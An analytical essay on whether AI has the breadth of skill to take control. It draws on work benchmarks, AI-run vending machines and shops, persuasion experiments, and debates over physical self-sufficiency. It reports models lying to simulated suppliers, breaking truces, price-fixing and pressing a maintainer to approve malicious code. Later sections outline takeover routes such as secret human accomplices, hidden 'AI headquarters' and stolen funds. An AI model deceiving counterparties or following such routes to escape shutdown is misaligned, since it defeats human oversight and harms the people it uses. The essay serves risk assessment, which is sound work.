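The papers on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared in the same month and seemed to contradict each other. The best AI nearly matched professionals on GDPval, but the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed 97.5% of the projects. Both teams tested GPT-5, which had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the freelance projects, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference.

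The tests differ partly in what counts as a success. GDPval mostly compares single documents, and each request specifies the document's scope exactly. A freelance project may need a 3D model, several animations and the source files, all consistent, and a client can refuse the whole project because one part is bad. If a project has four independent parts and an agent does each as well as a professional 39% of the time, all four will be good enough only 2.3% of the time, which is close to GPT-5's actual success rate.

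But this explanation fits later results badly. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval counting ties, or 50% without them. If the explanation were right, the model should have completed between 6% and 25% of four-part projects, but it completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and its tasks usually produce a text or an office document. The Remote Labor Index includes more video, 3D design and music, partly because graders needed to see or hear the result. Mazeika and colleagues found that 46% of the AI deliverables were poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Agents often couldn't check visual work well enough to notice their own mistakes. The few successes were mainly in audio, images, writing and code for interactive charts.

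Results within the Remote Labor Index count against the more obvious explanation that the freelance projects are harder because they take people about four times as long on average. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased, so it doesn't calculate a time horizon from them. The models couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

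This result supports the view that breadth matters, because it suggests that across a wide mix of work, the type of task predicts failure better than its length does. The evidence isn't conclusive, because even the best model succeeded on only about 38 projects, too few to rule out a modest decline in success on longer projects. On GDPval, models did worse on longer tasks. Length may be a good measure of difficulty only when the tasks are similar.

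### How an average hides breadth

A test suite's headline score is normally an average, so a broad system and a narrow one can get the same score. On a test that covers ten occupations, for example, a system that succeeds at 60% of the tasks in every occupation has the same average across occupations as one that succeeds at every task in six occupations and at none in the other four.

| Measure | Even system | Uneven system |
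|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 60% | 60% |
| Lowest score | 60% | 0% |
| Share of occupations above 50% | 100% | 60% |
| Share of occupations above 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Chance at a project needing three random occupations | 22% | 17% |
| Chance at a project needing five random occupations | 8% | 2% |

The last two rows assume that a project needs one success in each occupation. The even system does better at both kinds of project, and its advantage grows with the number of occupations. But the uneven system always succeeds at a project that needs only its six strong occupations. The even system has a 22% chance of success if such a project needs three of those occupations, and a 5% chance if it needs all six. Which system is more dangerous depends on whether there is a workable way of taking control that needs none of the four occupations in which the uneven system fails.

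The mean is a sensible measure of economic value because a company can use AI for the six occupations and employ people for the rest. For loss of control, the lowest score is closer to the weakest-link model, but it depends on which occupations the test includes, so adding one irrelevant job could reduce it to zero.

Scores for single occupations also depend heavily on luck. The public part of GDPval has five tasks per occupation. If an agent had a 60% chance of passing each task in all 44 occupations, it would still have a 36% chance of failing all five tasks in at least one occupation. The full set has 30 tasks per occupation, which reduces the effect of luck, but the margin of error for a single occupation would still be about 18 percentage points either way.

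The share of occupations above a threshold is less sensitive to one unlucky result, and it distinguishes the two systems. Like any count of domains, it depends on the threshold, so a suite's results should include the share at several thresholds and the score in each occupation, so readers can see where the gaps are.

Real results are uneven in the same way. On GDPval, the strongest models came close to professionals in government, retail and wholesale work, but every model did badly in some other sectors. Results on GDPx were even more uneven. In November, Kan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model overall and had the top scores in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design, but nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

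A model that scores zero may still be able to do some of the work. GDPx's makers chose very hard tasks, and an older model, Opus 4.6, scored 30% on APEX-Agents, where two of the three occupations are investment banking and corporate law. Some low scores also reflect refusals. GDPx's makers say that safety filters lower the scores of models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the field of making AI do what people intend. A model that could break into a network but refuses to in a test would seem to have a narrower range of skills than it does.

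An overall score can also rise because of a single domain. thezvi quotes a score of 37.6% for GPT-6.2 Astra on GDPx's alignment tasks, compared with 9.3% for Fable 5.2, the previous best. If GDPx weights its 11 domains equally, this difference alone puts Astra 2.6 points ahead overall. Much of the gain came from asking permission before acting and not leaking personal data, so the higher average is little evidence of greater danger.

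### Which occupations matter for taking control

These suites test work that employers and clients pay for, and only some of the skills involved would help a system that people were trying to shut down. The table compares the skills such a system might need with the closest work in the suites.

| Skill | Closest work in the suites | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Handling money | Investment banking in APEX-Agents, quantitative trading in GDPx | Running out of money, passing a bank's identity checks |
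| Persuasion | Sales quotes in GDPval, advertisements in the Remote Labor Index | A person who can ask questions and refuse |
| Strategy | Management consulting in APEX-Agents | Opponents who respond |
| Hacking | Cybersecurity in GDPx | Skills that safety filters block |
| Technology research | Biology, chip design and materials science in GDPx | Laboratory work and manufacturing |
| Keeping machines running | No close match | Nearly everything |

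GDPx comes closest to covering Bostrom's list of superpowers, although its makers chose the domains based on revenue. It covers hacking, research and AI that improves itself, but not persuasion. GDPval covers far more occupations, but many of them involve tasks that would contribute little to taking control, such as answering questions about a government savings plan.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out some work because researchers can't easily standardise it. GDPval excludes manual work and tasks that require communication between people. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, projects that require talking to the client, jobs done in teams, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. These exclusions cover much of what a system would need to win people over or carry out a long plan, so an agent could score 100% on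 either suite without persuading anyone.

Nobody in these tests is trying to make the agent fail either. Even TheAgentCompany's simulated colleagues are there to provide information. The request also tells the agent exactly what to produce. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much such detail helps by cutting GDPval's prompts to 42% of their length on average, leaving out, for example, where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

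Low scores on the Remote Labor Index are not very reassuring, because most of its projects come from a market where anyone with an internet connection can buy the same work, at an average price of about $630. An AI system with money could hire a freelancer who didn't know who the client was. A missing skill matters most if it is hard to buy discreetly or is needed to get the money.

The results provide some evidence about working without supervision. When specialists reviewed the GDPval tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they rated about 3% of its failures catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or recommended fraud. That is at most about 2% of all its tasks. In a company, a supervisor might catch most such mistakes. Without a supervisor, an agent that made them independently at a rate of 2% would have a 64% chance of at least one uncaught mistake in 50 tasks.

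Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, and some that would ruin an employer, such as recommending fraud, might not ruin an escaped system. But misreading its own failed experiment, as Astra did, would matter, because a system that people are pursuing has to recognise when its plan isn't working.

To measure loss-of-control risk, a test suite would have to start with the possible ways an agent could gain control and include the occupations each one requires. A route through finance, for example, might require a bookkeeper, a trader, a company lawyer and someone who deals with the bank. Graders could then report the agent's lowest score across the occupations on each route, and try to stop the agent as it carries out the route.

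## Running businesses, handling money and persuading people

Tests based on occupations mostly leave out earning a living and persuading people. To study these skills, researchers have given AI agents shops to run, first simulated and then real, and have tested AI against professional persuaders.

### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave AI agents $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to keep. The two founded Andon Labs, a startup that tests how well AI runs businesses. They chose work in which every step is easy, such as emailing a wholesaler or setting a price, so that the difficulty would lie in keeping it up for months. They also point out that many scenarios of dangerous AI require a system to acquire capital. A second agent stands in for the person who fills the machine and collects the cash. A language model writes the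 suppliers' replies, and a formula determines what customers buy:

sales = base sales × price effect × day and season × weather × variety

If a drink has a price elasticity of −2, for example, charging 10% more than the usual price loses about 20% of its sales.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average over five runs in early 2025, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In another run, which collapsed within about 18 simulated days, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account. Across all the models, the timing of breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's working memory filled up.

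Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder. It lasts a simulated year, during which some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance. The table combines the benchmark's leaderboard with later results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average balance after a year, from $500 | Share of the $63,000 estimated for a strong human strategy |
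|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the $63,000 is Andon Labs' rough estimate of what good play could earn, not a person's actual result.

The best score has risen by about $822 a month, almost in a straight line. At that rate, AI would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000. This shows that profits need not double every few months even when software time horizons do. The two trends don't contradict each other, because dollars and time horizons are different units.

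The ranking also differs from rankings on other work. Fable 5.1 tied with Astra for first place on Epoch AI's office tasks but made about a third as much money here, and Opus 5.5 made less than the older Opus 5. Better behavior might explain some of the lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. But Astra earned the most, and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

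### Bargaining with simulated suppliers

The best models do well partly because they get good prices, and several get them by lying. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, and the rival matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

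Agents have also tried to gain power over competitors when several run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model planning to supply a competitor with stock so that the competitor would depend on it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces and proposed or joined price-fixing schemes, though it had recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate US law. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, so developers can apparently change this behaviour within one generation.

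These bargaining skills would be useful to a system with no employer. It is less clear how well they would work on people, because a real wholesaler can call the old distributor to check a customer's claims, and may stop dealing with a customer who lied.

Other researchers have since simulated larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) lists tests in which agents run a supermarket, an online shop, or up to four online shops that share a warehouse. The shared-warehouse test comes closest to logistics, though the agent still moves only simulated goods.

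### Real shops

Results in real shops have been much worse. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a vending machine in Anthropic's office. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase lost money because of mistakes and discounts that customers learned to exploit. The second phase went better, but the companies had introduced a newer model, new instructions, new tools and extra roles at once, so nobody can tell which helped.

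A similar machine at the Wall Street Journal started with $1,000. According to Futurism, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and soon went broke. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that the Journal's reporters had deliberately persuaded it to give away all its stock.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, with an AI manager called Luna. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs and held about 20 interviews. It also found painters and other contractors online, briefed them by telephone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує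 штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

Luna could set up a business but did not run it at a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that soon after the opening Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders said was unlikely. Bloomberg put the early loss at about $13,000, and the shop was still unprofitable in mid-September. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), relaying the New York Times, reports that, among other mistakes, Luna kept ordering candles, bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale, and made errors in the staff rota that closed the shop for several days.

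Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, managed by an AI called Mona, has done no better. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model equal or exceed the café's revenue. In the simulation, running Astra for a whole year cost $810, about a twentieth of its final balance.

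The particular mistakes made at the two young shops are more informative than the losses, which are not strong evidence by themselves. Many shops that people open also lose money at first, and Andon Labs didn't run a matching shop under a human manager.

### Length, people or judgment

Some failures came from the length of the job. Luna wrote an attendance policy when the shop opened and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna let this go on for months. The information was available throughout, but Luna didn't look for it until Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for existing policies. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee.

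Dealing with people caused other failures. In July an employee told Luna to expect a half-hour delay, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna had replied "no stress, get here safe", and it recorded the matter as no issue. It could have seen that the shop opened late without remembering anything from months earlier. The discounts in Project Vend and the giveaway at the Wall Street Journal were also failures to say no.

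Mona's worst mistake was one of judgment. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese account of the café, explains that Mona saw unsold pastries being thrown away in summer and stopped ordering fresh food. Lunchtime customers now walk in, find almost nothing to eat and leave. Avoiding waste is a poor goal for a café. If it buys ten pastries for $1 each and sells five for $4 each, it throws half of them away and still makes $10. The café still had no fresh food in November, after Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model.

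This mistake would have been harder to notice in the simulation, because its formula supplies customers every day regardless of what the agent did last month. Real customers who find the counter empty twice may not come back.

Length and judgment also interact. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of the error in 95 failed agent runs. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure appeared much later. The error was usually a wrong decision or an invented fact. If fatal errors were rare and equally likely at every moment, the typical one would occur about halfway through. In 72% of the runs, the agents received evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

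This pattern resembles Luna's months of late shifts, though most of the runs were short web-research tasks and an AI model annotated them. It suggests that long tasks often fail because an early misjudgment has time to do damage, not because the agent's performance declines over time. Better notes would have helped Luna with the attendance policy, but they would not have corrected Mona's failure to realize that people want lunch.

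### Earning money without help

Even a profitable shop would be weak evidence that an AI could earn money alone, because Andon Labs supplied so much. CSIS compares the skills and resources needed for a harmful act to the rungs of a ladder, some of which an actor already has before AI adds any. Luna started near the top of the ladder, with capital, a lease, a bank card and a company that legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Humans also watch its messages and can step in. Andon Labs' earlier machines had similar support. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) counts seven of them in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of more than $14,000, or about $2,000 each before subtracting the cost of the goods.

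Freelance work needs less capital, and the Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of the pay. The best model succeeded on 15.8% of projects, and the average price was about $630, so an agent would earn about $100 per attempt, less than the $150 that model was allowed to spend on each. An agent that took only work it was good at, such as audio or writing, could earn more. It would also have to find clients, which the test did not require.

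Trading is the route that would need the fewest dealings with people. Opus 5.5 had the top score for quantitative trading on GDPx, but that doesn't establish that it could make money in a real market, where it would have to do better than other traders, many of whom can rent the same model. Its middling result as a vending operator is another reason to be cautious about the score.

An escaped system might survive on an income too small to interest investors. The smaller models that copied themselves in Palisade Research's tests each ran on one specialised processor. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, one processor would cost $17,520 a year, a little more than the $15,015 profit Astra made in simulation. The trials with real customers have not produced anything close to that profit.

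### Persuading strangers

AI has a far better record in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

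The table gives the average shift in opinion, in points, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

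The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

Most of the AI's lead seems to come from its speed, which lets it put more information into a conversation. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did as well as the coached debaters. Under those limits, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted the size of the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

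In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The difference of 14.7 pence is well established (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1), but the ratio is much less certain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

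At 21 pence a conversation, an AI would need about 47,000 conversations to raise £10,000, though it could hold many at once. The participants were paid to talk to the AI, and the money they gave away was a bonus they had just received, so the result doesn't show that an AI could persuade a stranger to hand over savings.

### From a changed opinion to loyalty

Most of the change in opinion disappears within months. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants five to ten months after the opinion studies. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, so AI kept a much smaller advantage. In the donation study, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations about four and a half months later.

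A system trying to stay out of human control would need supporters who keep helping when it becomes difficult, perhaps after the police have asked them to stop. The experiments are a poor test of that because they used single conversations with strangers, and no friend or employer argued the other side. The researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because an AI could talk to the same person every day for a year.

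The average effect may also be the wrong measure, because an escaped system might need only a few very committed helpers, whereas a political campaign needs to shift many people slightly. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. AI can therefore reverse some opinions, but supporting a policy in a survey takes much less commitment than breaking the law for someone. In July, Mythos 5 pressed a software maintainer to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

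Directing an organisation takes other skills, such as noticing when people aren't doing what they agreed to, settling disputes and refusing requests. Luna had formal authority and could offer wages, but it still couldn't get a shop assistant to arrive on time. AI agents are also easy to persuade, as the free stock at the Wall Street Journal shows. Even a system that was very good at persuading people could be talked into giving away everything it had.

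### Which of these skills AI lacks

AI is better than experts at changing a stranger's opinion by text and at winning a small donation. It bargains well with simulated suppliers, though nobody has compared it with professional buyers. It does much worse than a strong human strategy at running a simulated business, and probably falls further short of a competent shopkeeper at running a real one. Its ability to trade for profit, keep people's loyalty or lead a large group against opposition is unproven.

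AI companies' newest models can do software tasks that take a person days, yet similar models have failed to keep a café stocked with food. This supports the claim that AI lacks breadth, and the ability to do even longer software tasks would not obviously fix that. Persuasion, which depends entirely on people, is already among AI's strongest skills, so the gap isn't simply between software and everything else.

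The evidence is weaker on how long the gap will last. AI's failures at stocking a café, managing staff and refusing discounts may all come from misjudging what people want and what they will do next. If so, better judgment could close several gaps at nearly the same time. A system might also manage without the skills it lacks. It would have no reason to open a café, and it might persuade a capable person to run its affairs.

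## Whether an AI would need physical capability to take control

A person who agreed to run an AI's affairs could also replace its broken servers. An AI that can get such help whenever it needs it could be dangerous without any competence at physical work. If AIs can't reliably get such help, people keep a veto over them until machines can do the physical work.

### How far dependence protects people

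AI systems run on chips that eventually fail, in buildings that need cooling, with electricity from power stations that people operate. The newsletter Understanding AI lists jobs that few if any robots are agile enough to do, including repairing overhead power lines, underground cables and failing servers. An AI that killed or drove away the people who do these jobs would soon stop running.

Cutting off some supplies would stop an AI sooner than cutting off others. A data centre that loses its electricity stops when its backup generators run out of fuel, typically within days. Cutting off the supply of new chips would take years to stop it. If 10% of an AI's chips failed each year, for example, it would still have half of them after six and a half years.

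The veto is also hard to use because no one person can exercise it. If one electrician refuses to repair a data centre, the company sends another. Refusal works only if many people agree that the AI is a threat and act together, and they may hesitate if their hospitals and banks rely on the same systems.

### RAND's extinction scenarios

In May 2025 RAND, an American think tank, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

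They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are too numerous and too spread out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI would therefore also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. In the third scenario, industry manufactures gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. A few hundred million metric tons would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but an AI would have to get industry to produce that much without inspectors noticing.

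Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things in order to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

If any one of them were missing, the attempt would fail, so this is a weakest-link model.

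According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report accepts either human help or generally capable robots for the second requirement, a way for AI to act physically. The fourth requirement is stricter because the AI is trying to kill everyone. As a pandemic killed the people who run power stations and data centres, the AI would probably shut down before it could reach the last survivors.

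*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that people who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted, including causing human extinction.

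The example is weaker than it looks because the Dutch surrendered to an army that already had tanks and bombers. But the reply is right that killing everyone is much harder than taking control. RAND studied extinction, so its fourth requirement should not be read as a condition for loss of control.

### What it would take to do without people

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone that would end the human veto entirely. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support it.

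Such a population of AIs would have to repair, and eventually replace, everything that keeps it running. To grow, it could start by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the data centres and power stations to run them. All this requires more breadth of competence than any other outcome in the debate over AI takeover.

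To be self-sufficient, an AI would need machines already in place as well as the ability to operate without people. If humanity died out while people were still running the power stations, even a very capable AI might not be able to build and deploy robots before the grid failed. Cotra expects the need for machines to delay self-sufficiency by no more than a couple of years, since AI companies and their suppliers would rush to automate whatever they could.

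Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debates her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects the software controlling them is the bigger problem, in which case general progress in AI would help a great deal. Lee points to hands, batteries and the cost of repairs. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose delivery robots worked well on pavements, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but delivery robots still aren't everywhere.

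Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error. Her argument about profit is more convincing for chip factories than for the thousands of minor suppliers behind them, where automation would be less profitable, and for those suppliers she relies on general-purpose robots.

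Cotra wants researchers to track how many people the AI population needs to keep it running. She guesses the number is in the tens of millions today. To fall from 30 million to 1,000 within ten years, it would have to shrink by about 64% a year. She thinks a large AI population might eventually manage with millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would need far more people, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. Even if robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, for example, someone would still have to be there to do the rest.

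### People as hands

Other writers think AI could take control long before it could do without people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about disembodied AI for the same reason.

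Karnofsky assumes an AI system that can do anything a person working remotely can do, but his argument doesn't require it to be cleverer than people. Using an earlier estimate by Cotra, he calculates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sets a similar standard for "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Such an AI has no body, but it can use every interface available to someone working remotely, and it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

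An AI like this could pay, deceive, persuade or threaten people into doing physical work. Karnofsky suggests that it could give human allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and ask them to rent servers and buy land in return. A person would officially own the property, so the authorities would struggle to recognise the danger. The Existential Risk Observatory adds that an AI could hire people with money stolen from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges.

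Luna, the AI shop manager, hired contractors without trouble but couldn't manage an employee who was late. This suggests that an AI can hire people for single jobs more easily than it can run a permanent workforce, and a data centre needs reliable staff every day.

The need for secrecy would limit how many accomplices an AI could have, but the AI could still rely on a very large workforce as long as few of the workers knew what they were working for. If each accomplice has a 1% chance of going to the police, ten of them will all keep quiet 90% of the time, while a thousand will almost never do so. An electrician who believes that a data centre belongs to an ordinary company has no secret to reveal. Once the workers learned the truth, each would have to decide whether to carry on.

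The workers might not need much skill either. Cotra and Lee discuss people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI tells them. Lee thinks this could sustain a whole society at least a decade before robots could do all the work cheaply, if people were willing, though he hopes they wouldn't be. The arrangement also assumes that the AI knows what to tell them, so his doubts about unwritten knowledge apply here too.

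Of the five skills in the earlier example, physical work is probably the easiest for an AI to hire people to do, because a labour market for it already exists. An AI that couldn't persuade anyone or handle money would find it much harder to hire someone to do those things for it. A lack of physical skill is therefore less reassuring than a lack of skill at persuasion or finance, at least while there are still people for the AI to hire.

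### Using machines that already exist

Pumps, power switches and drones already take instructions from computers, so Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson slightly overstate the case when they write that digital AI acts on the physical world "only through human hands". In a scenario RAND wrote for an exercise, AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. A separate RAND paper warns that a software update may one day be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI, but says existing good practice could reduce the risk if companies applied it properly.

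Equipment of this kind would be more useful to an AI for threatening people than for operating without them. An intruder can shut off a town's water through the control system, but can't repair a burst pipe that way.

In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity as easily as modern chess programs beat the best players. The comparison does not address whether an AI would need physical capability. A chess program starts with the same pieces as its opponent, but a disembodied AI would start with no physical means of its own and would depend on humans for electricity. It would first have to win people over or take control of machines. A system far better than people at persuasion and technology might manage that, but the ease with which programs win at chess is not evidence that it would.

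### Three outcomes

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control. One likely reason is that people have different outcomes in mind.

| Outcome | Physical work the AI must do itself | What it still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| AI holds decisive influence over people who keep working | None | Nearly all physical work |
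| People cannot shut the AI down | Little, if it has enough helpers | Power, repairs and perhaps protection |
| AI survives without people | All of it | Nothing |

An AI could achieve the first outcome without robots if people did the physical work for it, as they do for human rulers. Depending on others does limit rulers, however. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that governments' need for taxpayers and soldiers has helped to keep them accountable. An AI that relied on people's work would have to keep enough of them paid, frightened or deceived, which takes skill at management and persuasion over many years. People would still have the physical means to stop it, so this would be a loss of control only if they could no longer agree to use those means.

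Making an AI impossible to shut down is harder, because by then some people are trying to shut it down. Karnofsky describes "AI headquarters", places where AI systems could safely run servers and factories. These might be on land that a human ally owns, or inside a company that doesn't know what its servers are doing. AI systems could also make a deal with a government, or acquire enough weapons that countries would hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small states now.

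How much physical competence an AI would need depends on how hard people try to shut it down. An AI running at a hidden site could buy electricity and spare parts like any other business. If the site were under siege, it would need its own power supply, a stock of parts, and staff prepared to stay. If the AI were instead running in thousands of ordinary data centres, people could cut the power to all of them, but doing so would shut down much of their own economy. That economic damage, rather than any ability to do physical work, would protect the AI.

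Cotra says that an AI would need to be self-sufficient before killing the last human, or it would destroy itself too, but that it could plausibly take over the world and stay firmly in control while people still did key physical jobs. Her view is therefore compatible with RAND's fourth requirement and with most of Karnofsky's argument. It conflicts with his argument only where he counts killing everyone as one form of defeat, and even then an AI could wait until it had robots to do those jobs.

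Much of the disagreement disappears once people say which outcome they mean. They can still disagree about how long an AI could hold on to power while it needed people. The strength of the human veto depends on whether workers would notice what was happening and refuse to work before the AI had used them to build the machines that replace them. The history of strikes and occupations may help answer this, but nobody has tested how people would behave towards an AI they depended on.

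### The industrial explosion

People might also give up the veto without any AI forcing them to, because replacing workers with robots would be profitable. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect three stages once AI can do all cognitive work. AI first directs human workers, which they argue could multiply physical output by ten within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and factories full of robots build more robots and factories, doubling in number about once a year. Finally, very small machines build things almost atom by atom.

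If they are right about the order, AI could gain decisive influence over people well before it could survive without them. During the first stage, workers would get used to taking instructions from AI, and their employers would have strong reasons to keep using it.

Binder estimates the speed of the second stage from official American figures on what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In a simplified version of his model, with a single kind of machine, the growth rate is

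g = s × r

where s is the share of output that goes into new machines, and r is the value of what each dollar of machinery produces in a year, after paying for materials and wear. The doubling time is 0.693/g. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. That implies an r of about 0.83, so reinvesting everything would double output in about ten months, close to his headline figure of a year.

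Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building factories faster would be pointless without people to work in them. Robots would remove the limit set by the supply of workers. Binder's estimate doesn't depend on any new technology apart from the AI itself.

He expects a slower start, because there are now few robots and few machines to make them. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Cotra puts current output of humanoid robots at thousands or tens of thousands a year. Going from 10,000 to 10 million in five years would mean quadrupling production every year, much faster than the yearly doubling that would come later.

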